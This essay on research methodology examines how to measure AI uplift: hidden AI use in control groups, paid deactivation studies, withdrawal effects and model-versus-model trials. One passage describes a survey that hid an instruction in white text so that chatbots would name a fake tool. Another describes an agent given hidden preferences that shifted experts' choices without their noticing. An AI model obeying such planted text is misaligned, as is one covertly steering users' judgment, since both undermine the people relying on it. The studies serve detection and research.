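The obvious route is secret use, where a participant asks a chatbot on a phone and types the answer into the study computer. In the Argentine trial, Cruces and colleagues told everyone not to consult outside sources and showed a warning to anyone who left the page. During the task, 31% of the control group left it anyway, as did 19% of the people who already had an AI assistant on the page. If about 19% of people leave for reasons other than seeking help, the remaining 12 percentage points roughly estimate the share of the control group that went looking for help, though some may only have used a search engine.

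A participant who obeys every rule may still read a language model's answer, because Google shows AI-written summaries with some of its search results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, told their control group to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. That works only if people remember to use it every time. Hong and colleagues instead blocked the summaries on the network. They also had to keep out AI built into services people don't think of as AI, such as Reddit Answers. Even then, participants may read ordinary web pages that someone wrote with a chatbot, which no firewall can remove.

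Spillover is contamination that comes through other participants, as when a colleague in the AI group passes on an answer or a trick learned from the AI. It can also happen within one person. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten of the participants alternated between tasks with and without AI, so they could use what they had learned from AI in the tasks without it.

### How much of the effect disappears

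Suppose everyone in the AI group uses AI, which raises test scores by 10 points on average. If some of the control group secretly use it just as well, the trial will find

measured gain = average gain − (share of controls who use AI × their average gain)

| Controls who secretly use AI | Measured gain if they are typical | Measured gain if AI helps them twice as much as average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
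| 10% | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 2 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because the people who expect the most from AI are the most tempted to break the rule.

AI summaries in search results expose everyone to a little AI. If they give the whole control group a third of AI's benefit, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 6.7, even though nobody has cheated and the study's records show no AI use. Spillover can affect both groups. If people with AI lose 1 point each because they spend time helping colleagues in the control group, who gain 2 points each, the measured gain is 7.

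### Correcting the estimate with a bad record

Researchers can correct for hidden AI use by calculating the complier effect, but only if they know how many control participants used AI, and participants who used it have a reason to hide it.

Cruces and colleagues saved a copy of each participant's answer every minute. They checked the answers of controls who had left the page for direct signs of AI, such as emojis or fragments of a chat, and found them for 6% of the whole control group. Another 7% had answers that suddenly grew by as many words as those of people pasting from the assistant. This check would still detect AI text that a participant reworded after pasting, because the pasted version would already be saved. It would miss an answer retyped from a phone, because the participant never leaves the page. It could also wrongly flag someone who had drafted the reply in a word processor.

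These errors affect the correction, which raised the gain for less educated participants from 1.24 standard deviations to about 1.7. If the check missed half the hidden users, then 26% of controls used AI, compared with 84% of the AI group, and the true gain is 1.24 ÷ (0.84 − 0.26), or 2.1. If no one it flagged had used AI, the gain is 1.24 ÷ 0.84, or 1.5.

Hidden AI use has less effect on the trial's main finding, that AI narrows the gap between education groups. The estimated rate of hidden use was higher among more educated controls (15%, against 11%), but AI helped them less. By these figures, hidden use raised the average score of each control group by about 0.2 standard deviations, so it hardly changed the gap between them.

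### What practitioners told RAND

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had run uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. Seven of the studies concerned worst-case misuse, and three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

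In the interviewees' studies, some control groups could use only basic internet search or software without AI, while others could consult human experts. Two studies could therefore report different uplift from the same model even without contamination. Paskov and colleagues class contamination as a problem that other fields have faced but whose standard remedies no longer work well enough.

The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, offering an amnesty to participants who admit using AI, handing out restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart and giving participants reasons to comply. Most interviewees had worked on just one uplift study, and nobody has compared these remedies with one another, so they are only informed suggestions.

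### What the remedies cost

Restricted laptops and blocked sites prevent AI use, which is better than trying to detect it later, but they can also take away resources people had before AI. Hong and colleagues wanted to know what a novice could do without outside help, so they blocked email and messaging as well as language models, and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. Most people in 2020 could have asked a stranger on a forum, so this control group had less help than they did, which could make AI look more useful than it is. The method also suits a laboratory far better than a software company, because few developers could do their normal work on a locked-down laptop.

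Keeping the groups in separate rooms or on separate schedules reduces spillover, and is still fairly realistic if people would work alone anyway. In an office or classroom, assigning whole teams or classes to one condition is usually more natural, but it requires more people. If each class has 20 pupils and 5% of the variation in scores lies between classes, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many pupils as one that assigns them individually.

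Monitoring doesn't change the work, though people who know their screen is being recorded may behave differently. It can also miss some AI use. The platform that Zhang and colleagues used recorded every request to its own models, but they could not rule out that participants had used others elsewhere. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes an online survey in which the researchers followed each open question with an instruction, in tiny white text, to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that doesn't exist. Anyone who copied the question into a chatbot risked submitting an answer that named it. This method would probably have missed someone who photographed the screen instead.

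Researchers should keep everyone in the comparison and use monitoring records to estimate how many control participants used AI. Several interviewees wanted to use monitoring to remove people who broke the rules, but that would be a mistake because it amounts to a per-protocol analysis.

An amnesty can also help estimate the share of controls who used AI. After the study, when their pay is safe, participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This takes away almost no realism as long as nobody hears about the amnesty beforehand, but it can't reveal AI that people used without noticing. Some will still not confess, and randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, could help. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin, so the share who used AI is (0.60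 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 20%. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person used AI, and the correction needs only the group's share. However, the coin flips make the estimate less precise, and with 76 controls the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way.

Incentives are the hardest to get right. Cruces and colleagues paid for performance, and the top prize for a task of about 20 minutes was worth more than 15 hours' pay at Argentina's minimum wage. That gave people good reason both to try hard and to cheat. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the people doing their written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no reward for good answers. But they also had little reason to persist with a hard question. If people without AI give up early while people with AI paste in a chatbot's answer, the measured gain from AI will be too large.

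For a task lasting a few hours, a supervised room with restricted computers is probably worth the lost realism. When a study covers weeks of ordinary work, researchers will do better to accept some hidden use and focus on measuring it.

### When an underestimate looks like safety

Cruces and colleagues call their estimates conservative because hidden AI use in the control group makes the benefit look smaller than it is. In a study of misuse, the same error is the opposite of conservative because it makes a dangerous model look safe.

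Suppose a company will add safeguards if its model at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. The true chance is 10% without AI and 20% with it. If 30% of controls secretly use AI, their success rate rises to 13%. The model then seems to multiply the success rate by only 1.5, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The trial would also need about 440 people in each group, instead of 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

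Early studies of biological risk found little or no uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made without one. Both studies tested what people could write down and used models that are now very old.

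Hong and colleagues tested what people could do in a laboratory, and supervised their control group more closely than most. The two groups worked in separate spaces on computers supplied by the study, and software recorded the sites and programs they used. In the exit survey, four controls admitted to using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. If the answers were honest, the control group used AI in at most 1.3% of its sessions. Leaving these four people out changed none of the conclusions. The weak point was the time outside the laboratory, where participants spent all but four hours of the day and only a promise stopped the controls from asking a chatbot what had gone wrong. The controls also knew how to use language models, because everyone had received four hours of training in them before random assignment.

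Even so, the small number of successes is a bigger reason for caution about this trial than contamination. The researchers had planned for 19% of controls and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of participants did. This left the trial with roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the average novice's chance of completing the core tasks by between 0.69 and 2.4, which could mean anything from a modest hindrance to a more than twofold gain. The AI group did get further than the controls at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI gave some real help.

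Only 5.2% of the people who openly had AI completed the core tasks. That figure doesn't depend on the control group, so it would be the same even if all five controls who succeeded had secretly used AI. A regulator concerned with how many novices could succeed, whatever the cause, can use it directly, but only for the models of mid-2025.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a far smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They gave ten employees with no laboratory experience the same three-day task. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only "non-AI resources from the internet".

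| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Even if AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. One hidden AI user among five controls could move the result by 20 percentage points. The researchers kept participants apart and watched them, which makes secret phone use unlikely, but they don't explain how they kept AI summaries out of the control group's searches. They also let an expert help anyone in either group who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's benefit by giving the controls another source of advice. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how people use AI and where it misleads them instead of pursuing statistical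 significance. That would help a company design safeguards, but not determine whether its model had crossed a numerical threshold.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Their 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers rose about 3.4-fold. The controls' low score limits how much they can have cheated. If a third of them had secretly used AI and done as well as the AI group, the control average would have been above 5%. Any hidden use would also mean the true gain was larger. Differences in policing are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast with the laboratory trial. AI of that period seems to have helped novices much more with answering questions than with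 working at a bench.

### Does anyone still have only the internet?

A control group that has the internet but not AI no longer resembles many people's lives. Someone planning to misuse biology in 2026 would have several chatbots to choose from whether or not another company released a model. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to name a realistic alternative to AI now that it is part of everyday tools. On this view, researchers who spend heavily on firewalls to keep AI out of the control group are comparing AI with a situation that nobody is in.

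This is a good objection if the decision is whether to release one more model, since the relevant comparison is with the AI people already have. It fails if the threshold refers to a world without AI. Suppose 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and each year's models add 3 percentage points. After four years, 17% can do it. Each yearly comparison with the previous models shows a rise of only 3 points, so a company that promised to act once AI had tripled the risk would never learn from those comparisons that the risk had tripled.

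The interviewees advised choosing the control group to match the threshold that the decision depends on. But as Kelly and colleagues observed, many thresholds don't specify whether the human already has AI, so companies and regulators need to settle that before researchers can follow the advice. Interviewees also suggested standard sets of permitted tools for control groups. If every study permitted the same tools, a control group in 2028 would at least have the same resources as one in 2026.

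Researchers could save money by recruiting one good AI-free group and comparing every later model with it. Active Site presents its 2025 results as a baseline for future studies, and they are useful for that. But old control groups have the same weakness as the hospital records in the artificial lung trials, because the people change as well as the treatment. Novices in 2028 may know more biology because a chatbot taught them at school, or they may be worse at finding things out for themselves. Researchers who compared them with the 2025 group would attribute either change to the new model. To avoid that, they will occasionally have to recruit new people who are willing to go without AI.

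## Paying people to work without AI

Researchers who need people to go without AI can pay them. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay current users of a technology to stop using it for a set time and compare them with users who keep using it. Economists have used the method to study social media, because by the late 2010s it was hard to find people who wanted Facebook and didn't have it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

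"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" studied what happened when people were paid to stop using Facebook. The researchers first found the lowest payment each person would accept, then randomly chose who would stop from those whose price was low enough. Comparing people who accepted with people who refused would have biased the results, since those who refuse probably use Facebook more. The people who stopped spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported greater well-being. They also valued Facebook less afterwards, so the price people name before giving something up may partly reflect a bad guess about how much they will miss it.

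### Getting an honest price

If researchers pay a developer whatever she asks, she has a reason to ask for too much. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure removes that reason by setting the payment at random.

Suppose $300 is the least a developer would accept to work for a week without AI. She writes down a price, and the researchers draw a random offer between $0 and $1,000. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she gives up AI for the week and is paid the amount offered. Otherwise, she keeps AI and receives nothing.

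| Offer drawn | She writes $200 | She writes $300 | She writes $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | Keeps AI | Keeps AI | Keeps AI |
| $250 | Stops, and is $50 worse off | Keeps AI | Keeps AI |
| $350 | Stops, and is $50 better off | Stops, and is $50 better off | Keeps AI, and misses a $50 gain |
| $700 | Stops, and is $400 better off | Stops, and is $400 better off | Stops, and is $400 better off |

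Her price affects whether she stops but not how much she gets, so she does best by writing $300. But a small lie costs her little. Writing $400 hurts her only if the offer falls between $300 and $400. That happens one time in ten and costs her $50 on average when it does, so her expected loss is $5.

People also have to understand the rule. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a buying version, in which participants bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. Anyone who bid enough would pay what the service cost the researchers, not the amount they bid. Participants first answered two test questions about imaginary bidders. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) used a list, asking people to accept or reject each of a series of sums for leaving Instagram for a month. The researchers promised to pick 1 respondent in 150 and carry out one of that person's choices. Carrying out so few choices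 is cheap, but it shrinks the penalty for a careless answer, since a $50 mistake costs a respondent 33 cents on average. It is still better than METR's survey question about giving up salary to keep AI, because nobody had to act on their answer to that.

The random offer can also serve as the experiment, because among people who wrote the same price, only chance decides who stops using AI. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect separately at each price. Comparing everyone who stopped with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because nearly all the people who wrote $50 will stop and few of those who wrote $900 will. Berry, Fischer and Guiteras (2020), in *Eliciting and Utilizing Willingness to Pay*, used this method to study a clean-water technology in northern Ghana. At first, households benefited regardless of how much they had been willing to pay. A year later, those willing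 to pay more were using it more and benefiting more, while those willing to pay little were worse off than they would have been without it.

If AI follows the same pattern, a trial that recruits only people who will accept a small payment to work without AI will understate its benefit. But METR's first trial suggests it may not, since the developers valued a tool that was slowing them down.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

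*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applied the method to AI. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Between May and July, 306 of them, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 did so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which would show messages sent from a phone. It couldn't detect the use of other chatbots on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants' own reports for that.

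The control group gave up AI for one day to avoid two problems. If only one group had abstained, its members could have guessed that the researchers expected abstinence to change them, and answered accordingly. People who disliked the idea of stopping would also have had a reason to drop out of that group but not the other. A day of abstinence gives everyone a similar experience and only slightly weakens the comparison, which becomes 14 days without AI against one.

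Payment did not keep dropout equal. Only 74% of the one-day control group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group. The difference in pay is a likely reason, because participants earned $80 for abstaining for two weeks and $5.71 for one day, on top of $22.25 for the surveys. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the uneven dropout.

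Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a further survey. People without AI also saw others in person more often, and some said they asked family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

Going without AI had no significant effect on time spent working. The estimate was a fall of 0.045 standard deviations, and its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.16. Productivity may still have changed, because an employee with fixed hours works just as long without AI but may get less done. A deactivation experiment on uplift would have to measure output as well as hours.

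To join the study, participants had to agree to give up AI for $40 a week, which is less than METR paid its developers for an hour in its second trial. That payment excludes anyone who would lose much income without AI, so the results describe people who use ChatGPT regularly but can do without it. This probably leaves out the developers who turned METR down.

### Using pay to find out who is missing

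Higher pay would bring in some of the people who refuse. If researchers also randomise the pay, they can learn whether those people gain more from AI than the people who join for less.

Suppose researchers invite 1,000 developers to work one week with AI and one week without, in random order. They offer $500 to a random half and $2,000 to the other half.

| | Offered $500 | Offered $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
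| Developers invited | 500 | 500 |
| Developers who accept | 100 | 250 |
| Tasks a week that AI adds | 2 | 3.2 |
| Total paid | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Anyone who would accept $500 would also accept $2,000, and chance made the two halves alike. About 100 of the 250 developers in the second column would therefore have come for $500, and they gain 2 tasks on average. The other 150 must gain

(250 × 3.2 − 100 × 2) ÷ 150 = 4 tasks a week

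So the developers who refuse $500 but accept $2,000 gain twice as much from AI as those who join for $500. A trial that offered everyone $500 would have cost $100,000 instead of $550,000, but it would have found a gain of 2 tasks, and nothing in its results would have revealed the error.

Half of the developers refuse both offers, so the trial has no data on them. The average gain for all 1,000 would be 3.6 tasks if they also gain 4, 5.6 if they gain 8, and 1.6 if they gain nothing. The pattern among those who joined makes the last figure look unlikely, but that pattern may not hold for those who refused.

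A Norwegian survey shows how risky it is to pay people to take part. In spring 2020, Statistics Norway asked a random sample of adults about their work during the first Covid lockdown, and offered them different chances of winning a card worth about $110. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) used official records of everyone's earnings to compare those who answered with those who didn't. The best offers raised participation from about 46% to 52%, but the people they attracted were even less like those who didn't answer. Before the lockdown, people who answered without being offered a prize had earned 18% more than the population, while those who answered under the best offers had earned 30% more.

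Dutz and colleagues traced part of the problem to a mixture of two kinds of non-participants. Some saw the invitation but thought the reward was too small, while others never saw it, and these groups differed from participants in opposite directions. An AI trial would have the same mixture. A developer who turns down $500 because she can't bear to work without AI may gain a great deal from using AI, but one who never opened the email may hardly use it. Researchers should record who opened the invitation and shouldn't assume that everyone who didn't join is an AI enthusiast.

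The test also needs a lot of data. In the invented trial, if the difference between a developer's two weeks has a standard deviation of 4 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.2-task gap between the columns runs from about 0.3 to 2.1. If each developer instead worked a single week, with or without AI, and weekly output had a standard deviation of 10 tasks, the researchers would need about 30 times as many people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had found little evidence of selection, and concluded that the study was too small to detect meaningful differences on all but one of its measures.

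Pay can change how people work as well as who joins. A developer who receives $2,000 for the inconvenience of an AI-free week may feel she owes the researchers extra effort. If she works harder only in that week, AI will seem to help her less, which could hide the difference the researchers are looking for. They can avoid this by raising everyone's pay to $2,000 after people have joined but before work begins. The two groups then earn the same but still differ in who accepted. In this example, the raise would add $150,000 to the cost, but it would also be fairer.

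Effort can also differ because people who believe AI helps may try harder when they have it. In *Selective Trials*, Chassang, Padro I Miquel and Snowberg (2012) study experiments in which results depend on effort that researchers can't observe. They show that suitable extensions of an ordinary trial can separate the effect of a treatment from the effects of effort and beliefs.

### Shorter trials and set tasks

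METR has suggested making its experiments shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers would comply. Even an enthusiast gives up little by working without AI for a single day, because she can usually postpone her urgent work until the next. Researchers could also afford a higher daily rate for one day than for a month, which could attract people who would refuse a longer trial. But many real tasks take more than a day, and anyone who can postpone the work where AI matters most will seem to manage well without it.

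Set tasks solve that last problem, because participants can't postpone or hold back a task the researchers have chosen. Everyone also does the same work, so the researchers can grade its quality against one standard.

However, assigned tasks may not resemble people's jobs. They have to be small and self-contained enough for someone new to them to start at once, which also makes them easy to hand to an AI. Suppose a developer spends 8 hours a week writing small new scripts and 32 hours on an old codebase she knows well. If AI cuts the scripts to 2 hours and the codebase work to 28, it saves her 25% of her working time. A trial that assigned only small scripts would find a saving of 75%.

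Set tasks also remove participants' familiarity with the code, which mattered in METR's first trial. A participant who will never see the code again has little reason to care whether anyone can maintain it.

Researchers could instead draw tasks at random from the developer's own list of outstanding work. The developer could still refuse a task, but the researchers would know which one and could ask her how long it would take with and without AI. The work would stay realistic, but developers would have to share the whole list, and some employers would object.

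### Losing AI and never having had it

However well researchers choose the tasks and the pay, they are taking AI away from people who are used to it, and those people may work worse than if they had never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In each, a randomly assigned group worked through a series of problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others had no AI. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

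| Final three problems | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having it | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

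In that experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well on the first test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and a professional with a deadline would have better reasons to persist. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or how it changes after years of use.

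If the effect carries over to real work, measuring uplift by taking AI away from people gives a higher figure than comparing AI users with people who never had it. Suppose people solve 95% of the problems in the second experiment while they have AI. The uplift is then 24 percentage points compared with people who have just lost AI, but 18 points compared with people who never had it, so taking AI away overstates the uplift by a third.

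This error makes AI look more useful, while refusals make it look less useful. The two errors may partly cancel, but that isn't safe to assume. This error also weakens METR's argument that its second estimate is a lower bound, at least for comparing today's developers with developers who never had AI.

Taking AI away can also understate its value, presumably because people keep what they have learned from it. This happened during the outages in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Whether the measurement overstates or understates AI's value therefore depends on whether people have forgotten more because of AI than they have learned from it. How long someone has used AI may matter too. In the ChatGPT study, loneliness fell further among people who had held an account for longer, but daily time spent using it made no difference.

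A longer period without AI could help separate the temporary effects of losing it from the effects of not having it. For example, a study could randomly assign developers to either keep using AI or go without it for four weeks.

| Tasks completed | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without AI | 7 | 8.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Measured uplift | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

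A one-week trial would measure an effect of 5 tasks, but 2 of those come from the difficulty of adjusting to work without AI. The later figure of 3 is closer to the effect of never having had AI. It is still imperfect because some skills may take longer than a month to return, and developers keep what they learned from AI. Part of the recovery may also be spillover, if developers without AI ask colleagues who still have it.

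Researchers who can't afford a month of AI-free work could pay for a few days of practice before they start measuring. If they randomise the length of practice, say none, one day or three, they can see whether measured uplift falls as people get used to working without AI again. Practice should help with rusty skills, but it may do less for someone who is simply miserable without AI.

More people refuse when they have to give up AI for longer. A developer who wants $2,000 for one week without AI will want at least $8,000 for four, since she can't put off her AI-dependent work for a month, and 250 developers like her would cost $2 million. On a fixed budget, a short trial can include more of AI's keenest users, but it measures their work without AI before they have had time to adjust. A long trial gives people that time but loses many of those users. I would not trust either to estimate what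 AI adds to experienced workers without some measure of the remaining error, such as from randomising pay in the long trial or practice without AI in the short one.

Neither remedy works for people who learned their job with AI. A programmer who started work in 2024 may never have written a large program without it, so during a month without AI she would be learning to work that way for the first time.

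## Comparing one AI system with another

A programmer who has never worked without AI can still join a trial that gives her one of two AI systems at random. Medical researchers call an existing treatment used as the comparison an active comparator. Everyone gets AI, and researchers randomly assign the model or version, the spending limit, or access to a particular feature. For example, a company wondering whether to raise its AI budget could randomly assign developers monthly limits of $100 or $1,000. Few people have a strong reason to refuse such a trial, although someone used to the newest model may not want to go back to last year's.

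### METR's pilot with two models

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 used this design. Participants needed about 4.4 hours of active work with Fable 5 and about eight with Opus 4.6 to make the same script equally fast, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Researchers record how far everyone gets in a fixed time, so slow workers don't leave gaps in the data. They count only active human time, which excludes the minutes when an agent works alone, but this makes a model that keeps people waiting look as good as one that responds at once.

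The size of the speed-up depends on which result researchers choose as the target. In these invented figures, the script takes 60 minutes to run at the start:

| Active hours worked | Running time, old model | Running time, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 4.4 | 29 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 16 minutes |

People with the new model get their script's run time down to 40 minutes twice as fast as people with the old model, and down to 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast. After eight hours, their script takes only 20% less time to run than the other group's. Nobody with the old model gets to 16 minutes, so the speed-up for that target is unknown.

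The measure also fails if an agent does nearly all the work. Someone who spends 10 minutes writing instructions and gets back work that would otherwise take eight hours would count as 48 times faster, which mainly reflects how little supervision the agent needed.

METR published the pilot as a research note, a format that gets less review than its main research. Even a very precise result would cover only one task. That task suits AI well because an agent can time the script after every change to see whether the change helped, and many research tasks don't provide feedback like this.

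A participant can also do a task for the first time only once, so researchers have to test each system on a different group of people. If completion times have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a trial needs about 12 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-fold speed-up. For a 1.2-fold speed-up, which may be a more typical gap between one model and the next, it needs about 120 in each group.

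### An agent with a hidden preference

Researchers can also give everyone the same model and vary one feature of it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* studied whether experts defer to an AI agent when a question has more than one defensible answer. In the study, 50 specialists in causal inference spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The data came from an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Participants had to decide, for instance, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). At the end, they recommended either expanding or closing the programme.

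A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of the five decisions. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so the effect of its preference was about 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. Its preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance (P = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned that last analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

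Asking participants about their choices would have missed most of this effect. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had started. That seems unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points.

Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference, so neither group had reason to feel deprived. Researchers comparing two models can hide the difference in the same way, unless users recognise a model by its speed or style.

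The 72-point difference doesn't show how much either agent changed experts' choices from what they would have been without AI. Suppose 80% of experts would have chosen yield per hectare on their own. The agent favouring that option would then have raised the share by 6 points, and the agent favouring the other would have lowered it by 66. If only 50% would have chosen it on their own, each agent would have moved the share by 36 points. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts still make the decisions that matter, and for that purpose the comparison between agents is enough.

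### When the new treatment only has to be good enough

Medical researchers often use an active comparator to show that a cheaper or more convenient drug is not much worse than the existing one. In these studies, called non-inferiority trials, they decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss they would accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that American and European regulators base the margin on two limits and apply the stricter. One limit preserves part of the existing drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is the largest loss that doctors would find acceptable.

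Suppose a company wants to replace an expensive AI assistant with a cheap one. An earlier trial found that the expensive one adds 6 tasks a week compared with no AI, with a confidence interval from 4 to 8. The company cautiously assumes a gain of 4 and wants to keep at least half of it, so its margin, the largest loss it will accept, is 2 tasks a week. In a new trial, staff with the cheap assistant complete 0.5 fewer tasks a week than staff with the expensive one, with an interval from 1.6 fewer to 0.6 more. Since even a loss of 1.6 is within the margin, the company can switch. If the interval ran from 2.4 fewer to 1.4 more, the difference would still not be significant, but the trial would not have shown that the cheap assistant was good enough, because the loss could be more than 2 tasks.

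*Through the looking glass*, an explanation of non-inferiority trials, points out that poor methods in such a trial can make a useless treatment look as good as an effective one, and nothing in the results reveals the mistake. In an ordinary trial, poor methods usually make a good treatment look useless. Customer-service agents at Alibaba used their AI assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. A comparison of two assistants there might have shown only about a fifth of the real difference between them, so a much worse assistant could have passed.

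European regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where that is ethical. The Education Endowment Foundation has announced a similar school trial for 2027, in which the Behavioural Insights Team will compare three groups: pupils revising with a guided mode of Copilot or Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI. If both modes do equally well and both beat ordinary revision, researchers will know that the test could detect a benefit. Pupils may also be more willing to revise without AI for a session than developers would be to work without it for a month. Where nobody will go without AI, a third group could use a much weaker model. Unless the trial can distinguish the weaker model from the two being compared, it can't show that those two are equally good.

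Non-inferiority trials also assume that the old treatment has the same effect now as it had in its placebo trial. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) calls this the constancy assumption. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six. Suppose that over six months, people given a new vaccine have twice as many infections as those given the old one. Researchers who relied on the two-month figure would calculate that the new vaccine was 90% effective, when the true figure was 76%.

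An old AI model's effect may not stay constant either, because its users may get better at instructing it or the software around it may improve. The old model may also be unavailable because the vendor has retired it or a government has ordered its withdrawal, leaving nothing to compare the new model with.

### PURPOSE 1 and an estimated control group

HIV researchers faced these problems once several preventive drugs worked and placebos became unethical. *Challenges in estimating the counterfactual placebo HIV incidence rate* calculates that a non-inferiority trial against an existing pill could need more than 15,000 person-years of follow-up in a population where 4 in 100 people a year would otherwise catch HIV. *Promising results of HIV prevention trials highlight the benefits of collaboration* (Schaefer, Donaldson and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators, researchers, companies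 and affected communities agreed to use a different comparison, an estimate of how many people would have caught HIV with no preventive drug.

PURPOSE 1 used this method to test lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, among adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. Researchers screened 8,094 people for HIV before the trial and gave those who had it another blood test to identify recent infections. In a simplified example, if 7,000 people test negative and 70 have caught HIV in the past six months, the rate is 70 ÷ (7,000 × 0.5), or 2 infections per 100 person-years. The actual calculation also adjusts for errors in the blood test.

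The researchers then randomly assigned 5,338 uninfected participants to lenacapavir or one of two daily pills. Everyone got both an injection and pills, one of which was a placebo, so nobody knew which drug they were taking. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* gives the results:

| | Participants | Infections | Infections per 100 person-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
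| Lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0.19) |
| Newer pill | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 (1.44 to 2.76) |
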